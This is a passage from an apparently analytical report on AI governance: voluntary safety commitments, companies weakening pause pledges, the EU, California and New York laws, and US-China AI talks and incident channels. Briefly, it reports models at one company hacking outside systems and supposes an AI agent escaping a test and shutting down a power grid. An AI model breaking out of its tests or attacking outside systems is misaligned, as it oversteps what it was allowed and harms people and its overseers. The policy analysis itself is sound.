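The plan's origins suggest that the institutes can influence a government. Burnham told the MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. His office said the warning came from his recent conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. The institute, which began around the time of the Bletchley summit, thus helped to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, though this has so far not changed any developer's obligations.

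Incident reports and independent checks could make racing less attractive if they gave each developer reliable information about the others. But as written, the guardrails set no penalties, don't limit the speed of development, and don't specify who would choose the independent experts. Some of this may become clearer before the G20 meets in Miami, since the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion by then.

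Britain has to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions while handling disagreements within its own government and warnings from technology companies, according to a Politico analysis summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Britain's first task will be to win consensus on technical standards, but a standard that all G20 members accept may be one that their companies already meet.

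Under the plan, the British government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is better evidence that meetings can delay legislation than the White House Accord is, because the government has openly put negotiation first. Ministers can reasonably reply that a British law would have limited reach over American and Chinese developers. But the AI Security Institute could exercise a legal right to see models before their release in Britain whatever the G20 decides. Under the government's timetable, it may have to wait until after November 2027 to get that right.

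## Whether companies kept the promises they made at meetings

AI companies' promises have been more specific than those of governments. The companies made the most important ones to the White House in 2023, at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and in the White House Accord of September 2026. The two White House agreements were American, but many of the companies that made promises at the summits also signed them, and researchers have studied the 2023 promises in detail. Companies have kept many of the promises that required little sacrifice. The promise that required the most was to stop work on a model that is too dangerous, and four leading developers have since weakened their versions of it.

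### The 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models for dangers such as help with weapons, using both their own staff and outsiders
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
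3. protect model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned and that a thief could use to run it
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. mark AI-made audio and images
6. publish reports on what their models can do and where they fail
7. study the risks to society
8. apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no way to monitor compliance.

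In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the promise about model weights into security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The researchers then searched each company's own publications for evidence. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

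The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure.) They did best on marking AI-made content, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and most of those got the points automatically. The eight that made such models averaged 84%.

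Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the American safety institute test their models.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, this is the selection effect that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described in treaties. But the six top scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety practices. Regular contact among its members may have helped them keep their promises, or the forum may have attracted the companies that already took safety most seriously.

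### How scorers treat missing disclosure

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an indicator if they found no adequate public evidence that it had done what it promised. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. The 53% average is therefore the share of promised actions for which there was adequate public evidence, and the true share may be higher. If companies had undisclosed actions that would earn half of the missing points, the true average would be about 77%.

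How strongly a company's silence suggests that it broke a promise depends on the promise. A company has a good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights, since the description could help a thief. But a reward for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it, so secrecy can't easily explain why the companies averaged just 34% on that promise.

The scoring could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual abuse material. A researcher who sees only public documents can more easily confirm that a programme exists than that it works.

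Wang and colleagues want companies that make a promise to publish a report about six months later, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. The second part would be particularly useful because a compliance score can't measure whether the promise changed what the company did.

### Testing before release after Bletchley

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, some companies agreed to let the British safety institute test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This understanding was looser than the White House commitments and did not specify how early the institute would get a model or how much access it would have.

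In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind had given the institute some early access but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a good idea but very hard to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected that companies could not go through a separate process in every country.

Some companies did better later that year. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and by December the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies kept the promise roughly on time if it only required them to start sharing models once the institute was ready, but late if it covered every major model from the day of the summit.

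The summit's contribution is harder to judge, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised the British government early or priority access to their models in June 2023, five months before Bletchley. Giving access also required fairly little of the companies, mainly staff time and perhaps a few days of waiting, since they could still release a model whatever the testers found.

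### The Seoul deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more demanding. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company's main promises were to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Each company also promised to release details of the thresholds before the next summit, which opened in France in February 2025. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that formal regulation would have to follow.

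Sixteen companies signed in Seoul, and the list later grew to 20. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added names as late as 7 February 2025, days before the deadline. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists six signatories without a framework in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other 12 companies have a framework for severe risks, though some of them had one before Seoul.

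The French developer Mistral is the clearest case of a missed deadline. In July 2026, about 17 months after the Paris summit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged it to publish a full framework and ranked it last of nine companies. Mistral replied that the index penalises open models. It argued that because its models can be downloaded, customers can add whatever safety controls they need and outsiders can examine the results (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). This is a reasonable argument about AI safety, but it doesn't explain why Mistral promised a framework. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, had not published one either, and the index criticised it for leaving the matter to Chinese regulators.

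### Late documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had a framework by the deadline, but critics accused it of breaking its promises about openness. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it, a document on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests, 22 days later. Google said that the March version was an experimental release and that it had tested the model beforehand.

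In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. The company told *Time* magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British institute, had examined the model.

Google may have run every test it promised, but customers, rivals and governments could not see the results while people were already using the model. Informing them is one of the few ways a voluntary promise can affect competition. The Seoul text did not define a release or set a deadline for publishing results, so Google could deny a breach without disputing the dates. A few weeks later, OpenAI avoided the issue differently by publishing no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

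### Frameworks weakened because of competition

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

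Anthropic went further in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped its earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

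According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and Meta, like these two companies, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause by the summer of 2026, and some of the four made their pledges depend on what competitors did. One of the institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

Anthropic's argument has some merit. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that promises to stop regardless of what its rival does agrees to accept the worst payoff if the rival continues. But if each company promises to stop only if the others do, they can all keep racing without breaking their promises.

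The changes support the sceptics on an important point. In Seoul the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control, and they made no exception for competition. They added the exceptions as rivals caught up and they stood to lose more by pausing. This hurt their reputations somewhat, but evidently not enough to stop them.

Companies have still held models back. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns. Sam Altman said the company needed to be able to make very confident claims about safety so that people would not be anxious. He may have been thinking of customers, regulators or the damage the model could do, but nothing in his explanation suggests that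 OpenAI halted the rollout because of what it had signed in Seoul.

### What the index can measure

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader than the study of the 2023 commitments. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded each company in the areas they knew best and could choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its planning for the most extreme risks.

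These grades measure how safe the experts consider each company's practices, so a company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade. Compliance with the Seoul commitments is only one of the 37 indicators. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A less worried panel might have given higher grades, but it would have found it hard to deny that the pause pledges had changed.

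The index relies mainly on public information too, and it acknowledges that it can't always distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. All nine companies were sent a survey to fill the gaps. Five responded, and the index had to assume that their answers were true.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about the accord at a state dinner for President Xi Jinping the week before, according to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He then reportedly drafted it himself. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026).

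The accord asks for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
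3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, though Trump called it "morally binding". At first it also gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for the technical controls by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor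 model safety’* (2026).

Deadlines let outsiders check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, whereas the 2023 promises were too vague to check in this way. But a company could hire a friendly auditor in December, give it little access and still meet the deadline. The auditor would be more useful if the companies agreed on what it could see and published its findings.

Keeping the accord would require much more change from some signatories than from others. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. Anthropic's framework already included third-party audits, according to the July index, so the accord probably changes little there. The same index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If SpaceX builds a competent safety team with real authority, that would be stronger evidence that a meeting had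 changed a company's behaviour than anything Anthropic is likely to do under the accord.

The hardest part could be giving the internal team and the board committee enough authority to act on safety warnings. On the day of the signing, as Basu noted, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can't stop executives from ignoring its warnings if they can overrule it. The board committee might, but only if its members are willing to delay a product the chief executive wants to sell.

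### Which promises became law

Some of these practices are now legal duties. The table shows the three laws that matter most to frontier developers.

| Law | Duties that resemble earlier promises | Maximum fine | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
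| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the act. To follow it, developers of the most capable models need a safety framework much like the one companies promised in Seoul. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta had signed the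 2023 and Seoul commitments, and it later signed the White House Accord, so it seems to have been more comfortable with promises that no regulator would use to judge it.

Companies scored worst in 2024 on their promise to protect model weights. The EU now requires this protection, and California requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they secure the weights of unreleased models. California can also now fine a large developer for violating its own framework, which makes the promise to publish one much firmer.

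The promise to stop has changed less. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to break a promise secretly, but it lets the company rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore legally abandon its pause commitment in 2026, and any other company can still do the same.

### Whether the fines are large enough

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $7.7 million an hour. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of that revenue, so the fine alone would give a company little reason to obey the law if doing so delayed a major model by even a day. A company might still comply to avoid repeated fines, lawsuits and embarrassment, and publishing a framework costs little.

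The European fine is much bigger, at three per cent of annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. For Anthropic, that would be around $2 billion if it kept selling at the same rate for a year. A company might still pay that to avoid a delay of several months. But the European Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and losing those customers could cost far more than the fine.

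The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that these frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. The timing suggests that the laws influenced what companies wrote, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would delay a profitable model.

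### Whether the summits led to the laws

The summits can't have caused the EU AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of general-purpose models in June 2023, a month before the first White House commitments. EU governments gave the act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that companies signed in Seoul.

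The summits may have influenced the details. The act tells officials to take account of international approaches when they draw up codes of practice. They wrote the code after companies had been publishing frameworks for more than a year, so they could borrow ideas that companies had already tried. Without the voluntary frameworks, they would probably still have required risk assessments, but they might have organised the assessments differently or taken longer.

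California offers better evidence that promises can lead to law. According to SB 53, major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Legislators used both the promises and the companies' uneven record as reasons for a law, which is close to what optimists predict.

But California's legislators had started before the Seoul summit. State senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required developers to have safety plans and be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, after much of the industry opposed it, and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. The voluntary frameworks may have made the second bill easier to accept, because most of the companies it covered already had one. They may also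 have weakened it by giving the governor an alternative that required little more than companies were already doing.

The frameworks predate the Seoul summit. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and six did so in the last week of October. The request probably led some of them to publish sooner, so the summits deserve some credit for spreading the practice. New York's law was influenced more by California's SB 53 than by any summit. The state legislature originally passed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version closer to SB 53, with much lower fines.

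Congress is now considering stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI as of early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release. None would override stronger state laws. Companies have been adding an exception to their own promises that lets them release a dangerous model if a rival has done so. If one of these bills passes, developers could no longer release a dangerous model for that reason.

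## What talks between the United States and China have changed

AI developers often cite China as their reason for not slowing down. When Dario Amodei announced his slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk", ABC News reported. Talks between the United States and China are therefore the hardest test of whether meetings can change incentives. Success would also matter most here, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese.

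The two governments have agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Nothing they have published suggests that the talks slowed a training run, changed a chip rule or delayed the release of a model.

### The talks of 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their diplomats held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Afterwards, the American government said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese government said it had objected to American restrictions on its technology industry. No second round had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

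Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they affirmed the need for humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments. This committed the United States to nothing new, since it had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022. In early May 2024, an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to make such a promise, so China changed its public position within about six months. The Geneva talks may have helped, but nobody has shown that China ever planned to let AI make that decision.

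The Lima statement also placed no limits on the commercial race. Sixteen days later, the Biden administration tightened its controls on exports to China of chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need.

### Three leaders' meetings in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in one year (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). The two presidents discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

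The September meeting produced more. The weekend before, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*. China's state news agency reported only that the two sides had discussed AI-related issues, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

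On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and called for AI to remain under human control. Xi proposed no rule, so his words did not strictly contradict Trump's.

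Within two days both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They seem to want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A month later China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). China had launched its own AI cooperation organisation in July, so Wang had an interest in presenting China as the side that wanted rules.

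After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump spoke of an agreement on guardrails without giving details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had also discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

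### What both governments confirm

The table compares American statements with two Chinese accounts from Xinhua. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official list of September outcomes, and *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports on Shenzhen.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
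| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Date of the next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to it | No mention; the list uses "AI" |
| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent expected it | No mention |
| Guardrails after Shenzhen | Trump reported an agreement | No mention |
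| Humans in military decisions | Bessent reported an agreement | No mention, though Xi wanted AI under human control |

The dialogue and the channel are the firmest results, because the two governments described them in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the descriptions side by side. The Shenzhen claims are weaker, because China may have understood the conversation differently or may not want to be held to it.

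Bessent described the military agreement in an American television interview the day after the meeting. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that chose its own target in the middle of a battle would break the first rule but might comply with the second. A written text would have made clear which rule the presidents meant.

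### Whether the dialogue has met

Roytburg reported that China's commerce ministry, on 24 September, called the Bessent-He talks just held in New York the two countries' first dialogue on AI. The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024. But the ministry's description explains why both governments, when they announced the dialogue, promised a "next" exchange in November.

It is less clear whether that exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. A week later the talks were still due, and no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The presidents then discussed AI themselves. Neither Xinhua's account of their meeting nor Bessent's interview mentions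 a separate meeting between officials. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, or their officials may have met privately.

The channel is at a similar stage. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described a notification system as something the United States was going to propose, a week after both governments had announced it. Most likely, the leaders agreed on the idea and left the details for later, such as what counts as an incident and what each side would have to tell the other. Neither was clear when Berkowitz reported the agreement.

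### Chips and copied models

The rivalry continued during the same months. Looser controls on advanced chips were among Xi's top requests for the September summit, according to Roytburg, but the New York talks did not cover chip controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls with new restrictions on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent confirmed afterwards that Nvidia's H200, which is not its best chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a licence.

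Export controls change incentives much more directly than a dialogue does, since they limit what a Chinese developer can train. They also give the United States something to offer, such as selling more chips to companies that let outside inspectors check how they use them. American negotiators kept chips out of the talks, which set aside what China most wanted and probably the strongest inducement they had. They had a serious reason, because more chips would help Chinese developers catch up, and those developers would still have the chips if inspections failed.

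The two countries also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in talks that July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

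If the American official is right, the argument that China makes a slowdown impossible becomes weaker. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese developers are six months behind and that half of their progress comes from copying American models. If American companies stopped releasing stronger models for six months, the Chinese developers would soon have less to copy. They might make only three months of progress in that time and still be three months behind. If little of their progress comes from copying, they would catch up. It is therefore hard for American officials to claim both that China depends on copying and that it would race ahead as soon as American companies paused.

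American officials still talk mainly about winning. Sedensky reported that Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown on the grounds that it would help China catch up. Bessent, who leads the AI talks, said in the same interview about the military agreement that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

### Whether any decision changed

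The talks have not visibly affected the speed of development. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their slowdowns before Trump and Xi met in Washington, so the summit can't have caused them. Sam Altman's explanation concerned American rivals: "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote, according to ABC News. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that the dialogue that followed the summit included no commitment to slow down.

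American chip policy moved away from what China had asked for. The November restrictions probably had more to do with a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive had faced questions about a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, than with anything Xi said. They might have been even tighter without a summit that week, but no official has suggested this. Diplomacy may have influenced Trump's earlier decision, in December 2025, to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. That decision came after a trade truce and some weeks after Trump met Xi in South Korea, but it gave Chinese developers more computing power and so did not promote restraint.

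The talks could have had the most effect on deployment, since a rule about humans in military decisions would limit how armed forces use AI. But since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required autonomous weapons to allow for human judgment over the use of force, so the Shenzhen agreement may be shallow for the United States, in Downs and colleagues' sense of the word. Bessent didn't mention a cancelled weapons programme or a new order to commanders, either of which would be evidence of a deeper agreement.

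The same governments made more specific commitments in their economic negotiations. They identified $30 billion of goods in each direction for lower tariffs, and China agreed to buy at least 25 million metric tons of American soybeans over two years. Some of the difference is understandable, because AI incidents are harder to define than soybean purchases. But the governments could have named an office, a telephone number and a deadline for reporting incidents without solving any difficult technical problem.

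### What an incident channel can do

An incident channel is useful when one side might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and shuts down part of China's electricity grid. Chinese officials can trace the intrusion to American servers but can't tell whether the US government ordered it. They put the chance at 30%, and they will retaliate if it is above 25%.

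Suppose Washington sends a warning. Chinese officials believe that the United States would send one in 80% of accidents but would send one as a trick in only 20% of deliberate attacks. The probability of both a deliberate attack and a warning is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the probability of both an accident and a warning is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. After receiving the warning, the officials should put the chance of a deliberate attack at 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.56), or about 10%, and hold their fire.

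The warning helps only because an attacker would be less likely to send it. If an attacker would also send it 80% of the time, the estimate stays at 30%. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about cheap talk in less dangerous settings. A sender can make a warning more believable by including information an attacker would want to hide, such as which accounts the agent is using and how to lock it out. But those details could also expose the developer's security weaknesses to a rival government, so both sides have a reason to report less than they know.

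A channel also makes silence more suspicious. With the same numbers, if no warning arrives, the estimated chance of a deliberate attack rises from 30% to about 63%. But Washington might be silent because the company has not noticed that its agent escaped, or has not told anyone. New York's new law will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, and a crisis between two nuclear powers could be over by then. The channel therefore depends on companies reporting incidents promptly to their own governments.

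None of this slows development, because a developer that reports an accident can resume training the next day, and a government that receives the report gains no right to inspect anything. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, a channel that prevented crises could remove a reason for caution. In the earlier example, two cautious countries stay cautious only if the shared harm, *c*, is above 2. If a reliable channel makes accidental war less likely and cuts *c* from 2.5 to 1.8, each country does better by accelerating.

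That is a poor argument against having a channel, because the two countries are already racing, and in the model a lower *c* leaves two racing countries better off, with 4.2 each instead of 3.5. But it does show that a race can become less dangerous without slowing down. The September agreement was meant to reduce the danger.

### Whether channels come before agreements

Optimists see the channel as a beginning. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Sedensky that the decision to continue talking was itself significant and that other countries might copy the notification mechanism. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it set up because these could keep disputes from escalating. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’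 for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China's government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

Starting with an incident channel could make it easier to reach a later agreement on testing or deployment. To run a channel, officials have to agree on what an incident is, decide who answers the phone and learn how the other side investigates. The later agreement would need the same definitions and many of the same people. In an encouraging Cold War precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests that August.

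Sceptics can reply that the order of events doesn't show that the hotline led to the treaty, and that China has withdrawn from contact with the United States during the kind of crisis that contact was supposed to calm. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two armed forces were still working on a memorandum about crisis communication in September 2026.

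The AI talks have been fragile too. The Geneva dialogue lapsed after one round, and two years later Chinese officials called its successor the first such dialogue. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete globally, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

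The sceptics have the stronger argument so far. The optimists' best evidence is the Lima statement, which both governments published within months of their first talks, but it covered a decision that neither country seemed eager to hand to a machine. An agreement that required one of them to give something up, such as by delaying the deployment of a useful military system or trading access to chips for inspections, would be stronger evidence. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where, according to AsiaOne, they also have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

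## What closed-door meetings add

Executives, scientists and former officials also discuss AI safety in private, where they can admit fears and offer concessions that would embarrass them in public. But because these talks are private, nobody outside can hold them to what they said.

### The price of backing down in public

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon explained how publicity can make statements more believable. He modelled two governments in a crisis, each unsure how willing the other is to fight. Both have reason to exaggerate their resolve, so neither learns much from a private message that the other will not give way. A public threat is more informative, because a leader who makes one and then backs down looks weak at home and may lose office, which Fearon called an audience cost. Leaders who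 expect to back down therefore have a reason not to make public threats.

A promise of restraint can work in the same way. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a developer's payoff is 1 higher if it races than if it holds back. If breaking a public promise would lower its payoff by 1.5 because customers and staff would leave, the developer does better by keeping the promise. If it made the same promise at a private dinner, only the other guests would know, and their annoyance might lower its payoff by just 0.2, so it would race.

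Audience costs can also make it harder for leaders to change course. In Fearon's model, they grow as a crisis continues, until a leader may prefer fighting to backing down. Trump has declared "Whoever wins AI, wins!", so he would probably find a slowdown harder to explain to his supporters than if he had said nothing.

Researchers disagree about how large these costs are. In survey experiments for *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz found that Americans thought worse of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out of the dispute. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied real crises in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and concluded that leaders usually avoid threats that would trap them, and that the public cares more about the policy than about the leader's consistency. AI companies' audiences have been fairly forgiving so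 far. Four leading developers saw little visible loss of business after weakening their promises to pause.

### Why privacy can make agreement easier

David Stasavage set out the main argument for privacy, and its main drawback, in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004). In his model, representatives bargain on behalf of people who are unsure whether their representative shares their interests. When those people can watch, a representative may refuse to compromise in order to prove loyalty, even if a compromise would serve the people represented better, so the talks are more likely to fail. Privacy reduces this incentive, but it also lets a representative with different interests pursue them unnoticed.

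An AI executive who publicly offers to delay a model may look weak to investors, who are the main audience. In a private meeting, the executive could suggest the delay and drop the idea if rivals refuse. Private meetings also make it easier for executives of leading companies to pursue interests they share with each other but not with the public, such as rules that keep out new competitors.

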